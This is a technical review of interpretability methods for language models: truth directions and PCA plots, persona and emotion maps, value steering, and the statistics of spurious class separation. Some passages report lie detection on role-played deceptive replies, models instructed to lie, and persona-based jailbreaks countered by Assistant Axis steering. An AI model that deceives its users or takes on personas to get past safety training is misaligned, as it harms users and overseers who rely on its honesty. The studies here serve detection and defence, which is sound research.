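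Compound statements and German translations added no prominent third component, but the plane doesn't contain everything the model represents about truth. After the researchers removed the plane from the activations, a new probe could still separate held-out true and false statements about cities. It didn't transfer to other topics, which suggests that each topic has additional features that correlate with truth. When the training data also contained compound statements, the new probe did transfer to compound statements on other topics. Some general structure therefore lies outside the plane, but it has too little variance to stand out among the components. So the paper claims only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

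The researchers used the general direction to build a lie detector. Affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds along that direction, so the detector also measures whether a statement is negated. They tested it on 104 replies by LLaMA3-8B in role-played situations, such as one where an estate agent has a reason to hide termites. It classified 94% correctly, compared with 90.5% for the difference of means and 79% for logistic regression. All three were trained on simple factual statements. The researchers didn't test whether changing activations within the plane changes the model's verdict.

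### How the plane changes with depth

The study of LLaMA3-8B looked mainly at layer 12. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) followed the same two directions through all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity-sensitive direction, whose share was shrinking. If the general direction a and the polarity-sensitive direction b are perpendicular, the cosine of the angle between the affirmative and negated axes is (|a|² − |b|²)/(|a|² + |b|²). These shares give an angle of about 126 degrees at layer 7 and 90 degrees at layer 12. Consistent with this change, probes trained on affirmative statements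 ranked nearly all negated statements the wrong way round in layers 4 to 10, but ranked them correctly in the middle layers.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional plane reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth. The evidence supports this conclusion, since Marks and Tegmark's earlier plots of LLaMA-2-13B showed the same sequence of opposite, perpendicular and aligned axes. The sequence has now appeared in two generations of models, with two different methods.

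The depth of the transition varies between models. At layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, Vicidomini found a cosine of −0.415 between the affirmative and negated axes, an angle of about 115 degrees. The affirmative axis had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction reached 0.954.

A negative cosine means that b is longer than a, so b should dominate an analysis that ignores polarity. Vicidomini's data support this. He took pairs of true and false sentences, some affirmative and some negated, and computed the direction along which their differences were largest, without subtracting the average or using polarity labels. At layer 15, this direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction and only 0.157 with the general one. A truth detector based on this direction would get negated statements backwards.

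### What the plots added to the probes

Before these plots, other researchers had found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. An accuracy near 50% in such a test could mean that the model has no linear representation of truth for negated statements. The plots showed that true and false negated statements separated as clearly as affirmative ones, but along a different axis. This suggested the two-feature account, and that training probes on statements together with their negations could fix the failure.

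A researcher could have reached the same conclusion without a plot by fitting a second probe to the negated statements and measuring the angle between the two probes' directions, but they would have had to suspect beforehand that the axes differ. The clusters for "eighty" and "China" would have been even harder to find without a plot, since nobody fitting a truth probe would have thought to test for those words. The probe's accuracy might have dropped a little, with no indication of the cause.

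The plots were much less useful for determining what the separating direction represents. Researchers needed correlations and a control dataset to test whether it represents how probable the text is, and interventions to test whether the model uses it. These methods partly answered both questions, which arose from the plots.

### Claims without a template

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) plots activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model had to answer "True" or "False" under instructions to be honest, to be deceptive, or simply to assess the statement. For statements about cities, the points for true and false statements began to separate around layer 8 under every instruction and remained apart through layer 32.

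In two collections of open-domain claims, true and false statements didn't separate at any layer. Marks and Tegmark had used the same collections, which cover common claims and factual recall, and probes trained on templated statements still worked on them to some extent. Long and colleagues attribute the lack of separation to the claims' varied vocabulary and sentence structure, which dominate the leading components. The model's errors may also contribute. Under the neutral instruction, it judged only about 75% of these claims correctly, compared with 97% of the affirmative templated statements, so even a plot that perfectly separated the claims by the model's verdicts would mix some true and false ones.

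Uncurated claims did separate in the earlier plots, where Marks and Tegmark projected them onto components computed from city statements. Long and colleagues got a different result with components computed from the claims themselves. The two studies also used different models, so the comparison isn't clean, but a plane computed from simple, controlled statements may well show a difference in messy data that the messy data's own components miss.

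In the plot of cities under the deceptive instruction, the two clusters could stand for "true" and "false" or for the planned answers "False" and "True". Long and colleagues took the activation at the last token before the answer, where a model is likely to represent the word it is about to produce. When told to deceive, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged only 10% of the affirmative templated statements correctly, so its answers were nearly the reverse of the truth and would divide the statements into nearly the same two groups. The separation therefore doesn't show that the model still represents the truth while it lies.

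Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Honest and deceptive instructions, which contain different words, produced clearly different features around layers 10 to 16, both for claims about cities and for open-domain claims. PCA had failed at a different task, separating true claims from false ones, although Long and colleagues present the features as the structure it missed. They made no interventions, so we don't know whether these features cause the lies.

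Instructions can change a model's truth directions even when they don't ask it to lie. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple facts, the probe directions in early and middle layers were then almost perpendicular to those for the bare statements. Replacing the new prompt's final colon with a full stop didn't change the result in the layers where truth directions emerge. A truth direction that is visible in a plot of bare statements may therefore be nearly invisible in a plot of the same statements preceded by a question.

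Statements built from templates don't always separate either. Poulis and colleagues also used statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. They plotted layer 25 activations in a plane that contained the probe's direction, and true and false statements were almost indistinguishable, although the probe had an AUROC of 0.82. If the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width, that AUROC means the average scores for true and false statements are only 1.3 standard deviations apart, which is close enough for the two groups to look like a single cloud.

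Vicidomini found a similar pattern for a single direction. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, the leading direction of the differences reached an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.989 for a full probe. On 250 pairs that mixed obscure facts with questions about common misconceptions, the AUROCs were 0.638 for the single direction and 0.841 for the probe. He attributes most of the larger gap to the mixture of material, because a probe, unlike a single axis, can combine several directions. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also reports evidence in favour of linear probes. Logistic regression was among the most accurate methods, the difference of means did reasonably well, and small neural networks, which can draw curved boundaries, did worse than the linear classifiers.

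### When the first component measures length

A clear pattern in a plot may also come from the lengths of the activation vectors. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, examined this in Gemma 3 4B, using 85 prompts built from 17 philosophical cases. Some described impossible things, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. Others were paradoxes, open conceptual questions or coherent controls. The colours in these plots show those four categories, not true and false.

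At layer 12, the first two components captured 94.3% of the variance. The first alone captured 92.2%, and its correlation with the length of the activation vector was 0.99995. This can happen when the activations point in roughly the same direction and differ mainly in length. They then vary most along that shared direction, which becomes the first principal component. After Lee divided each activation by its length, the first component captured only 26.1%.

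The four categories didn't form separate clusters at any of the four depths that Lee plotted, but a linear probe at layer 18 could distinguish coherent from incoherent prompts with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 (the average of the accuracies for the two classes). Classifying prompts by their token counts gave 0.54, and classifiers based on words or letter sequences gave at most 0.52. The sample is small, and the probe may partly detect how the prompts were constructed, because every coherent prompt was written as a control.

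These results don't show that vector length explains the plots of true and false statements. Vicidomini did a related check for truth by scaling the differences between paired sentences' activations to the same length. In four small models, the leading direction barely changed, with cosines of 0.966 to 0.984 between the directions before and after scaling. So a few pairs with large differences did not determine the direction, but subtracting paired activations may already have cancelled much of the variation in length. For a plot of unpaired activations, a researcher can correlate the first component with vector length and repeat the PCA after dividing each activation by its length, as Lee did.

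## Maps of steering vectors for personas and values

In the plots of true and false statements, each dot is the activation of one input. Researchers also make plots in which each dot represents a concept, such as "pirate", "joy" or "tradition". They get one vector per concept by averaging the activations from many texts that express it. These maps show from six to several hundred concepts, and many of the vectors can also be used for steering.

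### What averaging removes

Suppose a model answers question q while playing role k. Its activation can be written as

x = m + r_k + s_q + e

where m is the overall average, r_k is what is typical of the role, s_q is the effect of the question, and e is whatever is peculiar to this response. If every role answers the same questions, the s_q terms have the same average for each role, so subtracting the mean of all the role vectors removes them. The e terms shrink with the square root of the number of responses. For 1,200 independent responses, their standard deviation is about 35 times smaller in the average than in a single response.

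Like any difference of means, a role vector still includes whatever regularly accompanies the role, such as a pirate's nautical words.

Averaging also hides how much the responses within each role vary. Suppose two roles have averages 0.2 units apart along some direction, and single responses vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1. With 1,200 responses per role, the gap between the averages has a standard error of only about 0.04, so the map shows two distinct points. But a threshold halfway between them would classify only 54% of single responses correctly. A gap between two dots in a concept map is therefore weak evidence that a probe could tell the concepts apart in one piece of text.

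### How the list of concepts shapes the map

For example, three concept vectors in two dimensions might be happy = (2, 1), calm = (2, −1) and sad = (−4, 0). Their average is zero, and their first principal component is the first axis. Projecting onto that axis separates sad from the other two but puts happy and calm at the same point, although the cosine between them is 0.6.

Removing the sad vector changes the average to (2, 0) and the centred happy and calm vectors to (0, 1) and (0, −1). These now have a cosine of −1 and lie at opposite ends of the first component. They are still 2 units apart in the full space, but their distance along the plot's first axis has increased from 0 to 2.

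The number of similar concepts in the list also affects the result. Adding ten near-synonyms of "sad" would add variance in that direction, which could change the order of the components. The "main axis" of a set of personas or emotions therefore depends on both the model and the list.

### A map of 275 roles

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed map of personas. Chatbots are trained to play one character, a helpful AI assistant, and the researchers wanted to know where this character lies among the others a model can play. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three open-weight models from 2024 and 2025.

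1. With the help of another language model, they listed 275 roles, including gamers, oracles and hives, and wrote five instructions for each.
2. They combined each instruction with the same 240 questions, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 responses per role.
3. A language model judged whether each response played the role fully, played it while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it. The researchers discarded the last group.
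4. For each role, they averaged the activations at the middle layer over all response tokens, separately for full and partial role-play. They kept an average if it came from at least ten responses.
5. They subtracted the mean of all these vectors and ran PCA.

A role could contribute two vectors, so the PCA used 448 vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama, rather than 275. Explaining 70% of the variance took 4 components for Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama. A plot of two components therefore leaves out much more of the structure in Llama than in Gemma.

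In all three models, the first component ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluators and consultants. Lu and colleagues suspected that it measured similarity to the default Assistant. To check, they averaged the activations from responses to the same questions with no role assigned, then projected that average onto each component. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default Assistant was 0.03 from one end of the first component and at least 0.27 from both ends of each of the next nine.

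The method may have contributed to this result. At least 102 roles in Llama and 188 in Qwen had two vectors each, one from responses that kept the AI identity and one from responses that dropped it, so the data varied along this dimension by design. A second map makes it unlikely that this is the whole explanation. For each of 240 character traits, the researchers took the average activation when the model was instructed to show the trait and subtracted the average when it was instructed to avoid it. The first component again had Assistant-like traits such as "conscientious" and "calm" at one end and traits such as "flippant" and "bitter" at the other.

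### Comparing the axis with a difference of means

Lu and colleagues then computed the direction without PCA, by subtracting the mean of the full role-play vectors from the default Assistant's mean. They call this difference the Assistant Axis. Its cosine similarity with the first principal component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model and above 0.60 at all layers.

A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. That is much closer than two random directions in thousands of dimensions would be, but up to half of the squared length of the Assistant Axis still lies outside the first component.

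Cosine similarity can't compare directions from different models, because each model has its own activation space. So the researchers measured how strongly each role aligned with a component in each model, then correlated these values across roles for each pair of models. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair. For the second, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. For the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama and close to zero between Gemma and either of them.

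Gemma's base version, which has not been trained to act as an assistant, gave components similar to the trained model's first three, with cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. But the base model was processing responses that the trained model had written. The result suggests that the base model already distinguishes these personas in text, but does not show that it would produce them itself.

### Steering along the Assistant Axis

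Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behaviour by giving the models 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asking questions like "What is your name?" Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to stop identifying as an AI. Qwen gave its own name when playing a debugger, but with steering it claimed to be a software developer called Alex Carter. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style.

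Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. The researchers used 1,100 jailbreaks that asked for a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. Without steering, these produced harmful responses in 65% to 89% of cases.

They also tried a gentler intervention, activation capping, in Qwen and Llama. If an activation's coordinate along the axis falls below a set minimum, the method raises it to that minimum, and otherwise changes nothing. With the best settings, this cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering the overall score on four tests of ability. The researchers chose those settings from many using the same measures, so the figure is probably somewhat optimistic.

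Steering along the first principal component had similar effects, but capping along it prevented fewer harmful responses. In Llama 3.1 70B, which is older than the Llama model in the main study, the first component didn't clearly separate Assistant-like personas from others, and the default Assistant didn't lie at one end. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using the difference of means for other models, where the first component may not have the same meaning.

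### What the persona map leaves out

The persona components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations from 18,777 ordinary chat responses. Lu and colleagues think much of the rest reflects the responses' content and grammar. The 70% figure describes differences among averaged role vectors, and averaging removes most of the variation due to content and grammar.

Position on the axis also only partly predicts behaviour. The researchers gave Qwen a role in one turn of a conversation and made a harmful request in the next. The further the first response was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. But "angel" and "demon" lie at a similar distance from the Assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers, so the difference between them lies in other directions.

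The components' names are less certain than their positions. The researchers chose the names by inspecting the roles at each end, partly with a language model's help. They describe the second component in Qwen and Llama as running from collective to individual, because swarms and hives are at one end and teenagers and amateurs are at the other. They put question marks after their labels for the third component. Only the Assistant Axis has support from steering tests.

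### Maps of emotions

Researchers can check a map of emotions against human ratings, so they rely less on their own interpretation of the axes. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are).

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) mapped 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, averaged the activations from the 50th token on, and subtracted the mean across emotions to get a vector for each emotion. They then removed from these vectors the principal components that explained half the variance in activations from emotionally neutral text. Their main findings held without this last step.

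The first component captured 26% of the variance and the second 15%. For the 45 emotions with human ratings, positions on the first component correlated with valence at 0.81, and positions on the second correlated with arousal at 0.66. The researchers regard this as a check that the vectors make sense. They don't find it surprising, because a simple model of word meanings might produce a similar map.

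Later studies replicated the valence result more consistently than the arousal result. Across six Gemma 2 models, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 for valence but 0.36 to 0.67 for arousal. The models' emotion vectors shared structure in more than two dimensions. A linear map fitted on some emotions could translate the vectors of other emotions from one model to another, typically placing each one nearest to the same emotion's vector in the second model.

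Arousal may be less consistent partly because the second and third components have similar variances. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), the first three components of a base Gemma model captured 26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. When two components have nearly equal variance, small changes in the data can swap or mix them, which could move arousal partly out of the plotted plane even if the model represents it just as strongly. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, arousal did appear in a mixture of the second and third components at some layers. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that no single component had a correlation above 0.54 with arousal, while the first component had a correlation of 0.89 with valence, so it fitted both directions to human ratings instead.

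Maps with few points require more caution. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) used only six emotions in models that process both images and text. Across 21 sets of vectors, the median correlation between the first component and valence was 0.90, ranging from 0.47 to 0.98. With six points, chance produces a correlation stronger than 0.81, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. The high median is more convincing than any single set's correlation, though the sets aren't independent because they share the same six emotions.

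A separate objection is that emotion vectors may only detect emotional words. In March 2026, Keeman argued in *Whether, Not Which* that earlier studies all used texts with explicit emotion words, so their results couldn't distinguish a representation of devastation from one of the word "devastated". Sofroniew and colleagues, whose study appeared in April, tested their vectors on prompts that didn't name the emotion. In one, a user reported taking a dose of Tylenol. Changing only the number of milligrams, from 1,000 to 8,000, increased activation along the "terrified" vector in later layers.

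Sofroniew and colleagues also steered with 35 of the vectors while the model chose between activities. The "blissful" vector made activities more attractive to the model, and the "hostile" vector made them less so. These experiments tested individual emotion vectors, so they don't establish that the model uses the two axes of the map themselves.

### A circle of human values

Psychology offers a more precise prediction about values than about personas. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values places compatible values next to each other on a circle and conflicting ones on opposite sides. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering vectors for these values have the same arrangement.

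They used a version with 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart on the circle. For two values k steps apart, the predicted cosine is cos(k × 18°), so it is 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. For each value, they sampled 200 questions, each with one answer that expressed the value and one neutral answer. They computed a steering vector for each value, subtracted the average of all 20 from each vector, and compared the cosines for the 190 pairs with the predictions.

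Subtracting the average mattered because people wrote most of the answers that expressed a value, while a language model wrote the neutral ones. Without the subtraction, any general difference between human and machine writing would have made all 20 vectors look alike.

The study compared seven methods. Four derive the vector from differences between the activations for the two kinds of answer. The other three, OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer, derive it from an objective that rewards the desired output. The table gives the rank correlation with the theoretical circle and the percentage-point increase in how often the model chose the answer that expressed the value. Both models are base versions.

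| Method | Circle, Qwen3.5-9B | Gain, Qwen3.5-9B | Circle, Llama 3.1 8B | Gain, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features (SAS) | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| Rotation towards the value (SphericalSteer) | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| Curved path (ODESteer) | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
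| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |

Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that vectors trained on outputs can steer about as well as the others without reflecting the structure of human values. The results for OPT and BiPO in Qwen support this. In Llama, however, the three methods that best matched the circle steered more than twice as well as any method trained on outputs.

Even the best match, a correlation of 0.51, is only moderate, since the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in similarity between pairs. The reported p-value, below 10⁻¹³, overstates the certainty because it was calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent, although they come from only 20 vectors.

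Some of the match may also arise because a single argument can express several values. If neighbouring values often occur in the same arguments, this overlap will make their vectors similar. When the researchers favoured examples with only one value label, the correlation for the difference of means in Qwen fell from 0.46 to 0.32. The correlation for unsteered activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, so the change of examples may account for part of the drop. Paraphrasing all the questions and answers made almost no difference.

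The study includes two-dimensional maps of the values, which the researchers aligned with the theoretical circle. Aligning any arrangement with a target makes it look somewhat more like that target, and plotting can also produce circles as artefacts. The correlations are better evidence because they use cosines from the full space.

Steering towards one value with the methods based on activation differences tended to strengthen its neighbours and weaken its opposites. Steering with the methods trained on outputs affected other values much less predictably. The circle was also weaker in the version of Qwen trained to follow instructions, where the correlation for the difference of means was 0.24.

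### A map without clear structure

In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) looked for structure in a much larger collection of vectors. HyperSteer is a network that takes a description of the desired behaviour and produces a steering vector for another model. Its best version also takes the other model's prompt as input, so it produces a different vector for each combination of behaviour and prompt.

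The researchers generated 2,500 vectors and plotted them with PCA and t-SNE. In initial experiments, they found no geometric structure among vectors that shared a concept. They suggest that the prompts in their test were too similar in meaning for any structure to appear.

Vectors for the same concept had high cosine similarity, but so did some for different concepts when their prompts shared a template or sentence structure. Averaging over many prompts would reduce this kind of variation. A version of HyperSteer without access to the prompt produced vectors that were much less similar across concepts.

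The vectors worked despite the lack of structure. On concepts not included in its training, HyperSteer's best version scored 0.93 out of 2 for steering Gemma 2 9B, compared with 1.09 for asking for the concept in the prompt. The version that did not take the prompt as input scored 0.63.

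## Planes chosen with the help of labels

PCA can leave a concept's direction almost entirely outside the plotted plane. A researcher who has labels can instead build a plane that contains the direction, but the plot may then separate the two classes even if their activations don't really differ.

### Building the plane

The first axis, a, is the direction of interest, either the difference of means or a probe's weight vector, scaled to unit length. The second axis, b, can come from PCA.

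1. Subtract the average from every activation.
2. Subtract from each centred activation x its part along a, which leaves x − (a·x)a.
3. Run PCA on the results and take the first component as b.

After step 2, the data have no variance along a, so b is perpendicular to a. Direction b captures the largest remaining variation, which is often nuisance variation such as topic.

If a is the difference of means, the two class averages have the same position on b. If a is a probe's direction, they can differ on b too. In the earlier two-number example, where the difference of means was (2, 0) and the probe pointed at −22 degrees, the class averages are 0.74 apart along b. A gap along b may therefore be part of the same class difference and not a second feature.

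The second axis can also come from a second probe trained on another property. Its weight vector w₂ is seldom perpendicular to a, so the researcher subtracts the part of w₂ along a and rescales the rest to get b. The plane then contains both probe directions and shows the true angle between them. But a dot's position on b isn't the second probe's score unless w₂ is perpendicular to a.

Fisher's discriminant gives only one useful axis for two classes. Its direction w satisfies Ww = δ, where W is the within-class covariance and δ is the difference between the class means. If the score along another direction u is uncorrelated with the discriminant's score within the classes, then uᵀWw = 0. Since Ww = δ, this means u·δ = 0, so both classes have the same average along u.

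### Choice, motion and colour in the monkey brain

Neuroscientists used labels to choose axes for brain recordings well before the current plots of language models. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013, *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*) trained two macaques to judge either the main direction of motion or the main colour in a display of moving, coloured dots. A cue told the monkey which to judge, and it answered by looking at one of two targets. Single neurons responded to a mixture of the choice, the motion, the colour and the cue. The researchers therefore pooled 1,402 single- and multi-neuron recordings, most of them from separate sessions, and treated each monkey's pooled activity as a point in a high-dimensional space. Their method, targeted dimensionality reduction, has three steps.

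1. Average the responses for each combination of choice, motion, colour and cue, run PCA on the averages, and keep the first 12 components to reduce noise.
2. For each recording, use linear regression to estimate how strongly the firing rate depends on each of the four variables. The estimates for one variable, taken over all recordings, form a vector.
3. Restrict the four vectors to the 12 components and make them perpendicular to one another.

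The regression predicts the activity from the task variables, so the vectors are what Haufe and colleagues call patterns. A difference of means is also a pattern, whereas a probe's weights are a filter.

Each of the four axes combined several principal components, so a plot of two components would have mixed the variables. In the plane of the choice and motion axes, the activity moved gradually along the choice axis while the monkey watched the dots. It also curved away along the motion axis, and it curved further when the motion was stronger. The curves were about as large when the monkey was supposed to ignore the motion, which is evidence against the theory that the brain filters out irrelevant input before it reaches the prefrontal cortex.

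To check that the curves didn't come from noise, Mante and colleagues split the trials into two sets and estimated the axes and the paths separately for each. On average, the paths from one set explained 94% of the variance in the other.

In one monkey, the vectors for colour and choice were strongly correlated. Making the axes perpendicular removed this overlap and left little of the colour signal, so the researchers could not tell whether this animal filtered out colour early.

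Later work found more structure than one fixed axis per variable can show. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found that the context, the decision and the sensory input each occupy several dimensions, and that the activity starts to rotate after an early phase of steady accumulation. It is also unclear how the context affects the computation. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted the prefrontal responses equally well with a model in which the context changes the network's internal dynamics and one in which it slightly changes the inputs. According to *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, it is also uncertain whether axes found by correlation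 play any role in driving behaviour.

### Maps from latitude and longitude probes

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used probes to draw maps of the world from the activations of Llama-2 models. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. They then fitted ridge regression probes for latitude and longitude and plotted each place at its predicted coordinates. The published map for Llama-2-70B shows only places that were not used to fit the probes, and the probes explained 91% of the variance in the coordinates of such places. A plot made with PCA alone would have looked different, because the first several components grouped the names by type of place.

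The shape of the map might still come from the labels. Suppose the model had a separate direction for each country and no other geographical information. One probe could weight each country's direction by the country's latitude, and another by its longitude. Every place would appear at the centre of its country, and the dots would form a rough world map that the model didn't contain.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether a model represents more than which country a place is in by training probes with one country left out at a time. The error for a place was the share of all places whose predicted positions lay closer to its true location than its own prediction did, so guessing would give 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probes had seen no places from the same country. The probes put the omitted countries in roughly the right direction but not at the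 right position. If the model represented only country membership, the probes would have had no basis for placing them. The researchers regard this as weak evidence for a real spatial representation, because features for larger or overlapping regions could produce the same result. For New York City, omitting a borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, close to guessing.

Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons whose weights resembled the probe directions. In Llama-2-7B, fixing the activity of one of these neurons, matched to the time probe, changed the decade that the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. Emneby and colleagues later intervened on birth years and also changed the same model's predictions. But both experiments concern time, so they don't show that the model uses the plane of the map.

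### Separation from pure noise

A plot of the same points that determined its axes can show two clear clusters where there is no difference at all. Suppose n activations in d dimensions are pure noise, with a standard deviation of σ in every direction, and a researcher labels half of them "true" at random. In each dimension, the average of n/2 activations has a variance of 2σ²/n, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 4σ²/n. Over d dimensions, the squared length of the difference of means is therefore about 4σ²d/n, and its length is about

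2σ√(d/n)

The first axis points along the difference of means, so this length is also the gap between the classes in the plot. For 200 activations in 4,096 dimensions, the gap is 2σ√20.48, or about 9σ. The spread within each class along the axis is still about σ, so the clusters are about 9 standard deviations apart. The class averages typically differ by only 0.14σ in any single dimension, but projecting onto the axis combines all 4,096 differences so that each one widens the gap.

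These chance differences do not carry over to new activations. The expected gap between the means of two new groups of 100 is zero, with a standard error of 0.14σ. A threshold that separates the original points perfectly classifies new ones correctly half the time.

A real difference can look almost the same as noise. If the true averages are 4σ apart, the gap in the plot is about √(16 + 81.9) = 9.9σ, compared with about 9σ for noise alone. On new activations, the gap along the same axis is about 16/9.9 = 1.6σ, roughly a sixth of the gap in the plot, because the axis points mostly along noise.

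Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which reduces the effect. The d in the formula then becomes an effective dimension, equal to the square of the sum of the variances along the principal components, divided by the sum of the squared variances. If it were 100, the gap for 200 points of noise would be 1.4 standard deviations. Reducing the data with PCA before using the labels, as Mante and colleagues did, also shrinks the gap. In the example with equal noise, keeping only 12 components reduces it from 9 to about 0.5 standard deviations, but discards any part of the concept's direction that lies outside those components.

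### Why a hyperplane can separate any labelling

A probe can separate noise even when the effective dimension is small, because it can give large weights to directions with little variance. To separate n points, it is enough to find weights w and a threshold c such that

w·xᵢ − c = yᵢ

for every point xᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. These are n linear equations with d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the threshold. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, the equations have a solution for every choice of labels.

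Points are in general position here if no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to the number of dimensions. A line can separate the corners of a triangle under any labelling. But if three points lie on one line, no straight boundary can separate the middle point from the other two. Points drawn from random noise are in general position with probability 1.

With more than d + 1 points, a hyperplane can separate only some labellings. Their number, for points in general position, is

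2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects from n − 1. For the four corners of a square, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two exceptions put opposite corners in the same class.

This result is known as Cover's function counting theorem, after an article from 1965, though Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, credited the count to several earlier authors. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the old points allows at least one label for the new point. It allows both if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a slight shift can then put the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension,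 so the count for n + 1 points is the count for n points plus the count for n points in one dimension fewer. (Orhan's version covers hyperplanes through the origin. A free threshold is equivalent to one extra dimension.)

The share of separable labellings equals the chance of getting at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. It is exactly one half at n = 2(d + 1), which is 8,194 points for d = 4,096. For this d, the share falls from 98.5% at 8,000 points to 1.2% at 8,400. The table compares the share with the gap that the difference of means produces from noise with equal variance in all 4,096 dimensions.

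| Number of points | Gap along the difference of means | Random labellings that a hyperplane can separate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.1σ | All |
| 1,000 | 4.0σ | All |
| 4,097 | 2.0σ | All |
| 8,194 | 1.4σ | Half |
| 20,000 | 0.9σ | Virtually none |

Perfect separation of a small sample doesn't determine the class of any new point. Cover proved that when n is at most d (again assuming general position), two hyperplanes can both separate the training points but put a new point in different classes. His calculation doesn't account for the clustering of real categories, which makes prediction possible in practice.

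### Data piling

The solution of the equations above gives every point in one class a score of 1 and every point in the other class a score of −1. Statisticians call this data piling. In a plot with w as the horizontal axis, the dots form two vertical lines.

Many directions have this property. In *The maximal data piling direction for discrimination*, Ahn and Marron (2010) studied the one for which the two piles are furthest apart. This direction extends Fisher's discriminant to small samples, and the two coincide when the sample is large enough. But in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, Carmichael and Marron (2017) note that Fisher's ratio has no well-defined maximum once some directions have no variance within the classes.

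In the noise example, turning the axis by about 13 degrees produces complete piling and reduces the gap from 9.1σ to 8.8σ. The deviations of the 200 points from their two class averages span only 198 of the 4,096 dimensions, so removing the part of the difference of means that lies in those 198 dimensions leaves a direction along which neither class varies. *High Dimension, Low Sample Size Data Analysis* (Ahn, 2006) plots a similar toy dataset, with 60 points in 4,000 dimensions, on planes that contain the piling direction.

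Common classifiers show a milder form of the same effect. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin, and points of the same class on the edge of that margin all have the same score. Carmichael and Marron proved that the machine's direction is the maximal data piling direction for the points on the margin's edges alone. When the classes are separable, unregularized logistic regression tends towards the same boundary, so a plot of its training data may also show dots crowded along two vertical edges. With strong enough regularization and classes of equal size, the support vector machine's direction becomes the difference of means.

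Piling on the training data therefore indicates that the axis fits those points very closely. The direction may still be useful, but only testing it on new points can show whether it is. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) reports that certain directions also pile up new data and classify them perfectly, in the limit where the dimension grows and the sample size stays fixed.

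### Held-out dots

The simplest remedy is to fit the axes on one part of the data and plot the rest. The 9σ gap in the noise example then disappears. If the held-out dots separate clearly, the separation is not due to chance differences in the training sample.

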